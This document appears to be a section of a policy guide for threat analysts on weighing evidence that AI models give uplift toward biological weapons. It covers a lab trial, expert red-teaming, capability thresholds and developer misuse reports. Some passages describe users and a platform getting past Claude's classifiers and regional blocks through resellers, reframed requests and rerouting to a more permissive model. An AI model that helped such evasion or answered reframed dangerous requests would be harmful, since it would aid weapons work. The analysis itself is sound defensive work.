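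Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but gave no technical guidance. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure of success, which the team had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

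| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

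The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for the question because the work turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, while the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The team had aimed for a statistical power of 90 percent, where power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. At the success rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes with some confidence in *Does frontier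 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI did not have a large effect. That seems fair for a very large effect, but a doubling would also matter a great deal in a step estimate.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These comparisons are not independent, because the same people appear at every step, so a few capable individuals could tip many of them. The only significant difference in success rates was for growing cells. It appears when the researchers exclude people who dropped out or attended too rarely, and it comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. The pooled estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data and gives an 85.5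 percent probability that AI helps with a typical task, but the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Righetti, who was also a senior author of this trial, set the threshold for laboratory skill at an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates completing a virology exercise within three months. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the group with AI anywhere from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better than the group without it. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the threshold, although the trial was shorter than three months and many of its participants had not yet finished a degree.

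More than half of the beginners in the group without AI managed to grow cells using only the internet. The task depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which specialists had regarded as tacit knowledge that people mostly learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An assessor who had assumed that this kind of skill stops nearly all novices should raise the starting estimate of what they can do without AI. For the full sequence, the starting estimate should be lowered.

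The trial left out several parts of an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, use the product of one task in the next or hide what they were doing. The team had also simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA assembly. The 6.6 percent success rate without AI should not go into a threat model as the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus, which would be much lower.

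### Why the experts' exam did not predict the result

The AI group had access to o3, the model that had done so well on the virology test, which makes this result the clearest warning against inferring laboratory success from knowledge. One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although the work involved judging by eye. But people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so too little use of AI does not seem to explain the result.

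*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way of joining them. The obvious explanation had been that a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back, as Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet anthrax factory would predict. The paper also found that 2026 models gave much more accurate advice.

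How long an analyst can rely on the trial's result depends on why the novices failed. If they failed because they could not learn to handle equipment from text, better models would help only a little, and the result would stay roughly valid for years. If many failed because the text was wrong, the result started going out of date as soon as models improved. Each explanation is probably true of some tasks. DNA assembly, where wrong advice did the most visible damage, was also one of the tasks that few people finished, so better advice there could raise the overall success rate substantially. The only way to find out is to put novices back in a laboratory with current models.

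Other hands-on evidence is thinner. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a test protein. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as very small, with ten participants at most, or very short. According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model. That finding is more worrying than the trial's, but an analyst would need a comparison group's success rate to estimate uplift and revise a step estimate.

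### Expert judgement, AI agents and design tools

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. This method can cover parts of an attack that no one could ethically test in a laboratory. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its experts to rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the kind of rare insights only a world-leading specialist could offer). The median rating from biologists was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4.

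These ratings are opinions from small panels, and they can vary widely. Two chemists rated the same model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. There is usually no comparison group, so the experts have to imagine how they would have done without the model. The ratings are most useful for showing which steps a model helps with and where it fails. Anthropic's reviewers thought Mythos 5.1 was very strong on literature and high-level planning, but prone to guessed quantities, overoptimistic plans and errors of scale. People who knew how to challenge the model caught these problems more often than others did.

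In a defensive exercise, Anthropic and a partner organisation paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models and asked each pair to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams did marginally better overall, but the best of the other three teams outscored one of the specialists' teams on every measure. Five teams are far too few to support a percentage, but the exercise suggests that AI could let a trained biologist work in a neighbouring field. Assessors may therefore be counting too few people as capable if they include only those with experience of a particular organism.

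Tests of AI agents measure how much of a task the system can complete without a human, which helps show whether a step still needs a skilled person. In 2025, AISI found that agents could search online databases for the genetic sequences that a design required, even from vague instructions, but struggled to assemble a complete design. AISI nevertheless judged that AI assistance could cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. By 2026, Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. However, a high score from an automatic grader does not always mean that the biology would work. Anthropic plans to retire one older test of DNA designs because it increasingly doubts that passing designs would be viable. It also suspects that the grader rejects some valid designs.

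Biological design tools are even harder to test. Testing a dangerous design would mean making it, so researchers measure performance on harmless molecules. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics used a puzzle in which the solver studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones that should score highly. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same puzzle to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than 90 percent of them at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score. It did better than at least three-quarters of them at design.

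A second test measured how well models could predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would still assemble properly. Mythos 5.1, relying on its own reasoning, did better than a basic use of ESM-2, a specialised model trained on proteins. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient indicators of the ability to design new biological sequences. The tests cover one early part of creating a new agent, and the humans had only two or three hours for the puzzle. But general models now do some of the work of specialised design tools, so an assessor can no longer estimate the danger from these tools by considering only the people who know how to run them.

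Developers of sensitive design tools sometimes limit misuse by publishing only part of the method or data. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation, built with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate such a tool from what is public. If they can, withholding a tool gives less protection than it appears to, and an analyst should not assume that an actor without official access cannot get it. AISI expects agents to get better at this.

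### The sceptical case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that concern had run ahead of the evidence. It reviewed the published studies and found that the most alarming one, in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a pandemic, had no comparison group using only the internet. The research organisation RAND included such a group in a study with 45 participants and found no significant difference. OpenAI also found no significant difference in the experiment whose scores Walsh later multiplied together. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from an early Claude model but did not publish enough detail to show whether it was significant. The same contractor was involved in all three studies that had an internet comparison.

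Peppin and colleagues also objected to the reasoning that connects information to harm, because an attacker who found the information would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They thought the danger from design tools was limited too, because even AlphaFold's predictions had proved less useful than experimentally determined structures for some kinds of drug design. They concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk, and called for research on the whole chain of steps, with proper controls and realistic conditions.

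Part of this argument was weak even in 2024, because a small study that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none. The later trial, for example, would probably not have detected a doubling in the number of people who succeeded. In reply, Brent and McKelvey argued more broadly that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than sceptics assume, but they had no laboratory results to support this.

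Newer studies have made the claim about information outdated. AISI found a large effect on written plans, with an interval far from zero, and the novices in the Scale Labs study clearly outperformed people using internet search. The judgement on design rests on tools from 2024 and earlier and on the difficulties of drug development, so it offers little evidence about agents that now match the best human candidates on a design puzzle.

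The objection about the chain of steps has held up much better. Hong and colleagues ran roughly the trial the sceptics had asked for, and found that high scores on written tests did not translate into completed laboratory work. No public study has followed novices from a first question to a finished product, let alone through acquiring materials in secret. The sceptics' claim that AI adds little to the first step is wrong, or at least out of date, but they were right that an analyst cannot use a benchmark of that step to draw conclusions about the last one.

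### What developers have concluded

Developers weigh tests like these together to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

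Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats that model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, Anthropic also treated Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, as not reaching CB-2. Anthropic has said of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it applies the designation conservatively. A CB-1 designation is therefore best read as meaning that the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's "highly capable" rating in 2025 was similarly precautionary.

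Models are getting closer to the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, had not crossed it, but called that judgement much less clear than before and said that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That statement is more informative for an agency than the judgement itself, because a state programme or a wealthy group could gain a good deal from a system that cannot yet replace a world-class expert.

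The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2, but complained that Anthropic had not clearly said what result would have changed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's test results. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model, and no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The time saved matters to analysts even while feasibility stays low, because many would-be attackers give up when a project drags on.

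Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so two findings of "not crossed" from different months may not refer to the same threshold. An agency that records a developer's conclusion should also record how the threshold was defined.

### Applying a result to another model, user or set of safeguards

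A test result applies to one version of a model, used by one kind of person under one set of restrictions, but the agency usually wants to know about a different combination of these.

The most common problem with these tests is that they are out of date. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study stopped work in August 2025 and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Developers have since replaced every model the participants used. Newer models are unlikely to be less helpful when their safeguards are off, so an old positive result still gives a rough minimum, but an old finding of no effect does not rule out that current models help. According to AISI's report, freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones at the end of 2025, so a result for a restricted model may soon apply to one that nobody can restrict.

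An analyst who applies results from novices to experts could overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps. Experts can already complete many of the steps, so AI has less room to improve their odds. But they can also ask precise questions and reject bad answers, which the novices could not. When Anthropic had its science fellows try red-teaming, they also found that they needed their subject knowledge to get useful answers. A trial that finds little benefit for undergraduates therefore doesn't show that AI would give little help to a trained biologist working outside their speciality.

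Safeguards make the largest difference, and outsiders find them hard to track. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A test of Fable shows what an ordinary customer can get, and a test with the safeguards off shows what someone might get by defeating them or stealing the model. Both tests are useful, but they belong in different rows of the threat model.

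Even the first kind of test does not stay valid for long. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to stop it refusing harmless requests, but still blocked sensitive work such as virology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts over time. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 percent. Most models' scores hardly changed, but an agency using a launch-day test would not know which models had changed.

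Turning the safeguards off does not guarantee a worst-case result either. Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used an early version of Mythos 5.1 with its training against harmful answers removed, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed. The company suspects that this version also had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the finished model. The Scale Labs team found that refusals did not seem to keep novices from most of the relevant information, so the results of a test with safeguards on may sometimes be closer to those of a test without them than the developer intended.

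### From a trial result to a revised range

In the invented example for the step formula, a fifth of the people who reach production complete it. Suppose an analyst wants to revise that fraction. The actors are novices, and the best available evidence is the 2025 trial.

The analyst could use the trial's main result, a ratio of 0.79, but it is based on only nine successes. The pooled ratio of 1.42 uses all five tasks and is probably the better guide, provided the analyst notes that the researchers chose it afterwards. Multiplying 20 percent by 1.42 gives about 28 percent. The low end of the interval, 0.74, gives 15 percent, and the high end, 2.62, gives 52 percent. With every other step unchanged, expected successes rise from 0.002 a year to about 0.0028, or from one every 500 years to one every 350. The interval gives a range from one every 680 years to one every 190.

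That estimate is for mid-2025 models, and updating it requires judgement. Wrong advice was one cause of failure, and newer models give better advice, so the analyst might reasonably raise the central ratio to 2 and the upper limit to 4. An actor can also ignore a model that isn't helping, so the lower limit could rise to 1. The revised estimate for the step is then 40 percent, with a range from 20 to 80.

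The analyst should record in the file that the increase from 20 to 28 percent came from data and the increase from 28 to 40 percent came from their own opinion. A colleague who disagrees about newer models can then change only the second increase. The analyst should also check that the trial's participants resemble people who have already reached production. Those people would be more persistent than the average volunteer, and might have a higher baseline success rate.

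A repeat of the trial with current models would narrow the range, but it would have to be much larger. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the success rate from the internet group's 6.6 percent. They could use fewer people if they measured how far each person progressed instead of counting only those who finished.

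## Weighing signs of misuse on AI platforms

Trials and exams measure what people could do with AI, but they give no evidence about who is trying to do it. Developers have some of that evidence because using a hosted model leaves records with the company that runs it. An analyst can learn from those records what kinds of people are seeking help and with which steps, though their reasons are much harder to learn.

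### What a developer can observe

The most direct evidence is what users type and upload. Automated programs called classifiers flag or block requests that resemble dangerous work, and human investigators can then read the surrounding conversations. Users often reveal more than their question requires by pasting in draft grant applications, data files and progress reports. A draft may name a laboratory or funder, which links the work to an institution.

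A developer can also see how an account behaves, including where its logins come from and whether it shares a connection with accounts the company has already banned. These patterns can show that somebody is hiding, but not why. Several people may also use one account, because resellers buy access and pass it on to their own customers.

The fullest public example of such evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five biological cases. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of people potentially misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The company withheld the names of institutions and countries, partly because identifying working scientists could harm them, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It chose the cases because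 they were notable, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. None of the five involved its Fable or Mythos models.

### Five cases and a sweep

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger biological property. Investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The classifier had blocked every exchange related to the request, so Claude gave no help at that stage. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude then gave editorial help with written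 work from the same project, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. It did not specify which Claude model the project used.

Another researcher in a blocked region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Labels in the data suggested that the research group had physical access to virus samples, although the plan was at a very early stage. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical, which slightly understates it, because the help included study design as well as data analysis. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all the cases it investigated.

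In the third case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but Anthropic pointed out that the same knowledge would help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. The applicant was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers sharing a reseller's account. Claude did a lot of the work, but its uplift is unknown because Anthropic did not estimate how long the applicant would have needed without it.

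The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and to build a system for optimising them. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company did not name the models involved or give a separate estimate of uplift for either researcher. In May 2026 it banned both accounts for breaking its regional rules, so the bans do not establish that either researcher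 was making a weapon.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning their results could also help someone cause harm, but Anthropic did not say how many.

The sweep helps put the five cases in context by giving some idea of the ordinary activity around them, but it has no comparison group. Biologists at American and European universities also study dangerous viruses and toxins, so a similar sweep of their accounts would presumably find some dual-use work too. If the proportions were similar, the original sweep would show that scientists in the countries it covered use Claude, but it would reveal very little about what their governments intend.

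News coverage made the evidence sound stronger than it was. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 or so efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further and reported that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. An analyst who relies on press summaries could easily record a weapons programme in a threat assessment when the only evidence was a grant application.

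### Three explanations

The cases could come from an offensive weapons programme, from defensive research such as vaccines for troops, or from civilian scientists who wanted a better tool than their country allowed them. The explanation may well vary from case to case.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the main criticism of the alarming interpretation, which comes from Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. Koblentz argued that biological research is "not just dual-use like Anthropic said, it is multi-use", with civilian, defensive and offensive applications. The pathogens in the report already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute isn't proof of an offensive programme either, since the American armed forces also sponsor research on infectious diseases. Koblentz concluded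 that no one could tell from the report how, if at all, the work related to a state weapons programme.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, disagreed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If the researchers work in one of those countries, that is a reason to start with a higher probability of an offensive purpose. But this is evidence about governments, which could also employ virologists who have nothing to do with weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, took a position between the two, telling Volz that the company does not know whether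 anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research but finds it concerning that a military institution is doing gain-of-function work.

To decide between the three explanations, an analyst has to estimate how likely each observation would be if each explanation were true. An observation that is equally likely under all three doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however sinister it looks. The ratings below are rough judgements.

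| Observation | Offensive programme | Defensive research | Civilian science | Present in Anthropic's cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round a regional block | Expected | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| Studying a virus that already circulates | Plausible | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| A planned role for a military institute | Expected | Expected | Unusual | Yes, in one case |
| Keeping agents vague in progress reports | Expected | Plausible | Less common | Yes, in one case |
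| Publishing methods and results openly | Unusual | Plausible | Expected | Not stated |
| Working on mass production or delivery | Expected at some stage | Unusual | Very rare | None described |

Getting round the regional block is the most conspicuous behaviour in the report, but it is also the least informative. Anyone using Claude from a blocked country has to do it, even for help with a statistics problem. Koblentz acknowledged that evasion can reflect a wish for secrecy, which is one sign of a weapons program, but it can also reflect a scientist's wish to use the best available tools. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help their American and European colleagues already have.

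A false location, a throwaway email address and a reseller's account are largely one warning sign, because all three are ways to get past the same block. An analyst who counts them as three independent signs will become far too confident of misuse.

In the chikungunya case, some of the evasion came from the platform's developer rather than the scientists. The platform was a business, and the developer wanted to stop Claude's refusals from annoying customers. The developer's persistence after the ban therefore shows that demand was strong, but it is weak evidence of what any particular virologist intended.

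The request for vague descriptions in the toxin case is more informative, because a scientist does not need to hide a toxin's identity from a sponsor just to get past a regional block. The request fits a secret programme well, but it could also reflect ordinary military secrecy, a wish to protect an unpublished discovery, or fear that the classifier would interrupt the work. The researcher's stated therapeutic aims do not rule out a secret programme, because, as Anthropic noted, most scientists in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed that their work was basic or defensive.

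How much difference these observations should make can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 research efforts in blocked countries use Claude for work on dangerous organisms or toxins, and that 20 are offensive, 180 defensive and 800 civilian. All 1,000 had to get round the block, so learning that one of them did so leaves its chance of being offensive at 2 percent. Suppose also that 60 percent of the offensive and defensive efforts have a visible link to a military institute, but only 5 percent of the civilian ones do. Among those with a link, 12 are offensive, 108 defensive and 40 civilian. A link therefore raises the chance of an offensive purpose from 2 to 7.5 percent, but a defensive purpose is still nine times as likely.

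Evidence of work on delivery would raise the probability that an effort is offensive much more. If such evidence appeared in 30 percent of the offensive efforts with a military link, 2 percent of the defensive ones and 0.1 percent of the civilian ones, an effort with that evidence would have about a 62 percent chance of being offensive. That is still far from certain, because some defensive researchers study delivery to learn how to protect people.

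Most of the evidence that could help decide between the explanations is outside the platform. Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Security agencies can check these things if the developer gives them names. The published report leaves the names out, so outside experts can't do the same checks, and their disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

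Koblentz's point about circulating diseases applies better to the virus cases than to the toxin ones, since venoms do not threaten public health in the same way. But toxins also have peaceful uses. Botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon, is used to treat migraine. The criticism shows that the published facts are too weak to establish an offensive programme in any of the cases, though it does not rule one out.

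Anthropic treated the cases as evidence that people doing significant dual-use research linked to states of concern use its models despite the regional blocks, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. An analyst who accepts this can, with some confidence, stop assuming that a regional block keeps a state laboratory from using American models. They should revise their estimate of the state's intent much less.

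Estimates of uplift also need to account for what other models would have provided. If a competitor's model would have drafted the same grant application, access to Claude in particular added little.

### Other companies and criminal cases

OpenAI has published detailed reports on non-biological misuse. One of them, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), has separate headings for the actor, the activity that used AI, the activity that did not, and the impact. The same format would suit biological cases, where the laboratory work done away from the model matters most and is what the developer knows least about. Other companies have also described non-biological misuse. According to Anthropic, Google has published a report on attempts to copy AI models, and Microsoft has described a hacking method that also appears in Anthropic's own report.

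Most public knowledge about biological misuse of ChatGPT comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2026. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the newspaper's finding that hundreds of users around the world had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most queries concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers dangerously accurate, and the instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

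An analyst cannot turn "hundreds" into a number of would-be attackers, because some people ask out of curiosity or to test the system. A researcher writing for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, posed as a crime writer and asked a different chatbot how someone might spread a virus, to see whether it would refuse. In a developer's records, that conversation could look like the start of a plot. The period is also unclear. Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as arriving since that summer.

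Police and court cases offer better evidence of intent, because investigators can find purchases, accomplices and physical materials. But there are few such cases, and the best-documented ones involve poisons rather than contagious diseases.

The case closest to biological terrorism is an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a plant toxin. Indago's assessment, *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), links the suspects to an Islamic State affiliate and reports that the main suspect, a doctor, used ChatGPT and search engines for research and also had detailed instructions from a handler. PTI's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026) reports that investigators charged the doctor and two others in May, and the charges remain allegations. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that, after the arrests, police said they were still trying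 to determine how pure the ricin was and what the plan had been.

This case should raise an analyst's confidence that people accused of planning attacks with toxins consult chatbots. It does not show that ChatGPT gave the suspect any uplift, because the handler's instructions and an ordinary web search might have been enough. Pearl similarly argues that a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, as much as the chatbot they reportedly asked how to modify motorcycles for an attack.

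A case in Charlotte, North Carolina, shows how difficult it can be to prove what someone intended. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) describes a woman's arrest for attempted murder after police alleged that she had researched lethal combinations of prescription drugs. Her husband had contacted police with a handwritten note that listed drugs and included a reminder to delete conversations. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), which covers the husband's ongoing lawsuit, reports that investigators found the ChatGPT research, syringes and capsule-filling kits. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 because they could not prove an overt act and lacked preserved physical and medical evidence. If a search of a house and a suspect's digital records was not enough for a prosecution, a conversation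 log alone will rarely establish what a user meant to do.

Police in Pakistan arrested a teenager they suspected of trying to poison his father. The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance* reports that he allegedly asked several AI chatbots about making a toxic chemical. If so, each chatbot's developer may have held only part of the evidence.

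### What the records miss

The largest gap is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, its developer cannot scan their requests, ban them or refer them to the authorities. GNET warns that locally run models and encrypted applications can hide the early stage in which a person gathers knowledge. Agencies would then have to rely on later signs, such as purchases, travel or conversations with other people, which leave less time to intervene.

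Some actors already combine hosted and private models. In one of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases, a defence researcher in China used Claude alongside a separate model running on an internal network. Anthropic could study the work done with Claude, but had no record of what the private model did.

Open-weight models may also gain abilities from restricted ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Pearl suggests that the abilities of today's restricted models could reach an uncensored model in perhaps two years. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat few signs of misuse on a hosted platform as evidence that interest in biological weapons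 is low.

Records can be missing from hosted services too. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, often for good reasons such as protecting confidential data. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service. After the bans, its customers continued to reach Claude through partner companies that offered the same arrangement. Anthropic can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators cannot later piece together a project from months of messages.

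When one company's model refuses a request, users can try a rival's. The same platform sent biology questions to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not identify that model or report whether it answered. If dangerous requests to one company fall after it tightens its safeguards, the users may have given up or switched to another company's model. Only a comparison of several companies' records could show which.

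Careful actors are difficult to detect even on a platform that stores all user activity. Anthropic argues that users who talk openly about causing harm are often unsophisticated, because a capable user can split a project into requests that each look like normal science. Developers are therefore likely to catch people who are less competent, on average, than those they most need to find.

That argument can also mislead an analyst into treating harmless behaviour as evidence of a well-hidden weapons programme. An analyst who counts both suspicious and harmless behaviour as evidence of a programme could never clear any scientist. Harmless-looking work should lower the estimated chance of an offensive purpose, though only slightly if a skilled attacker's work would look much the same.

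All these gaps affect how an analyst should interpret the number of cases a developer reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of all concerning projects use one developer's models, that the developer has records for half of those, and that it recognises a fifth of the projects in its records. It will find 3 percent of the total, so five reported cases would imply about 170 projects. If better tools then let it recognise two-fifths, it will report ten cases the following year even though the number of projects hasn't changed. An agency therefore needs to know how a developer searched, and how that search has changed, before it concludes from a rising count that the threat is growing.

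## Deciding when to revise and how to state the judgement

Test results, misuse reports and new models arrive throughout the year, and an agency can't redo its whole threat assessment for each one. It needs a rule for when to reassess the threat, an office clearly responsible for doing so, and wording that shows readers what has changed.

### Calendar reviews and event triggers

The simplest rule is to revise on a fixed schedule, as with the Annual Threat Assessment. For the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community used information available up to 14 March. Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya grant request in May, so the public assessment can't cover that case until 2027. With yearly reviews, the average delay between an event and the next review is six months. Open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an ability found only in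 restricted models at the time of one edition could be available in an unrestricted model before the next.

Reviewing on a fixed date still has advantages. The review happens even if nobody has noticed a change, so it can catch slow changes, such as three steps each becoming slightly easier without a newsworthy event. It also gives analysts a reason to look for developments that lower the risk. The events that prompt a special review are nearly always bad news, so an agency that revised only after such events would keep raising its estimate, even if DNA suppliers got better at screening orders or a new vaccine reduced the harm an attack could do.

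Event triggers are faster, but each one has its own kind of false alarm.

| Event | What to revise first | Typical false alarm | What would make the trigger more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a capability threshold | The steps the threshold describes, for people with access to the model | The developer applied the threshold as a precaution, or had redefined it | Results from tests with a comparison group |
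| An open-weight model of similar ability appears | The same steps, for everyone | The model matches exam scores but is less useful in practice | The same independent tests on both models |
| A developer confirms misuse | Access to AI, then the number of attempts | The user was doing legitimate dual-use research | Evidence of purpose from outside the platform |
| A model's safeguards fail | What ordinary users can obtain | A tester found the flaw and the company fixed it at once | How long the flaw lasted and how many accounts used it |
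| DNA-order screening fails | Acquisition | A supplier mishandled a legitimate customer's paperwork | The same weakness at several suppliers |

The first event makes the second partly predictable. When a closed model crosses a threshold, the agency can immediately set a date, a few months ahead, to check whether an open-weight model has caught up. The second event has longer-lasting effects because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After the first, a company can repair a safeguard or withdraw a model, and the agency can then lower its estimate again.

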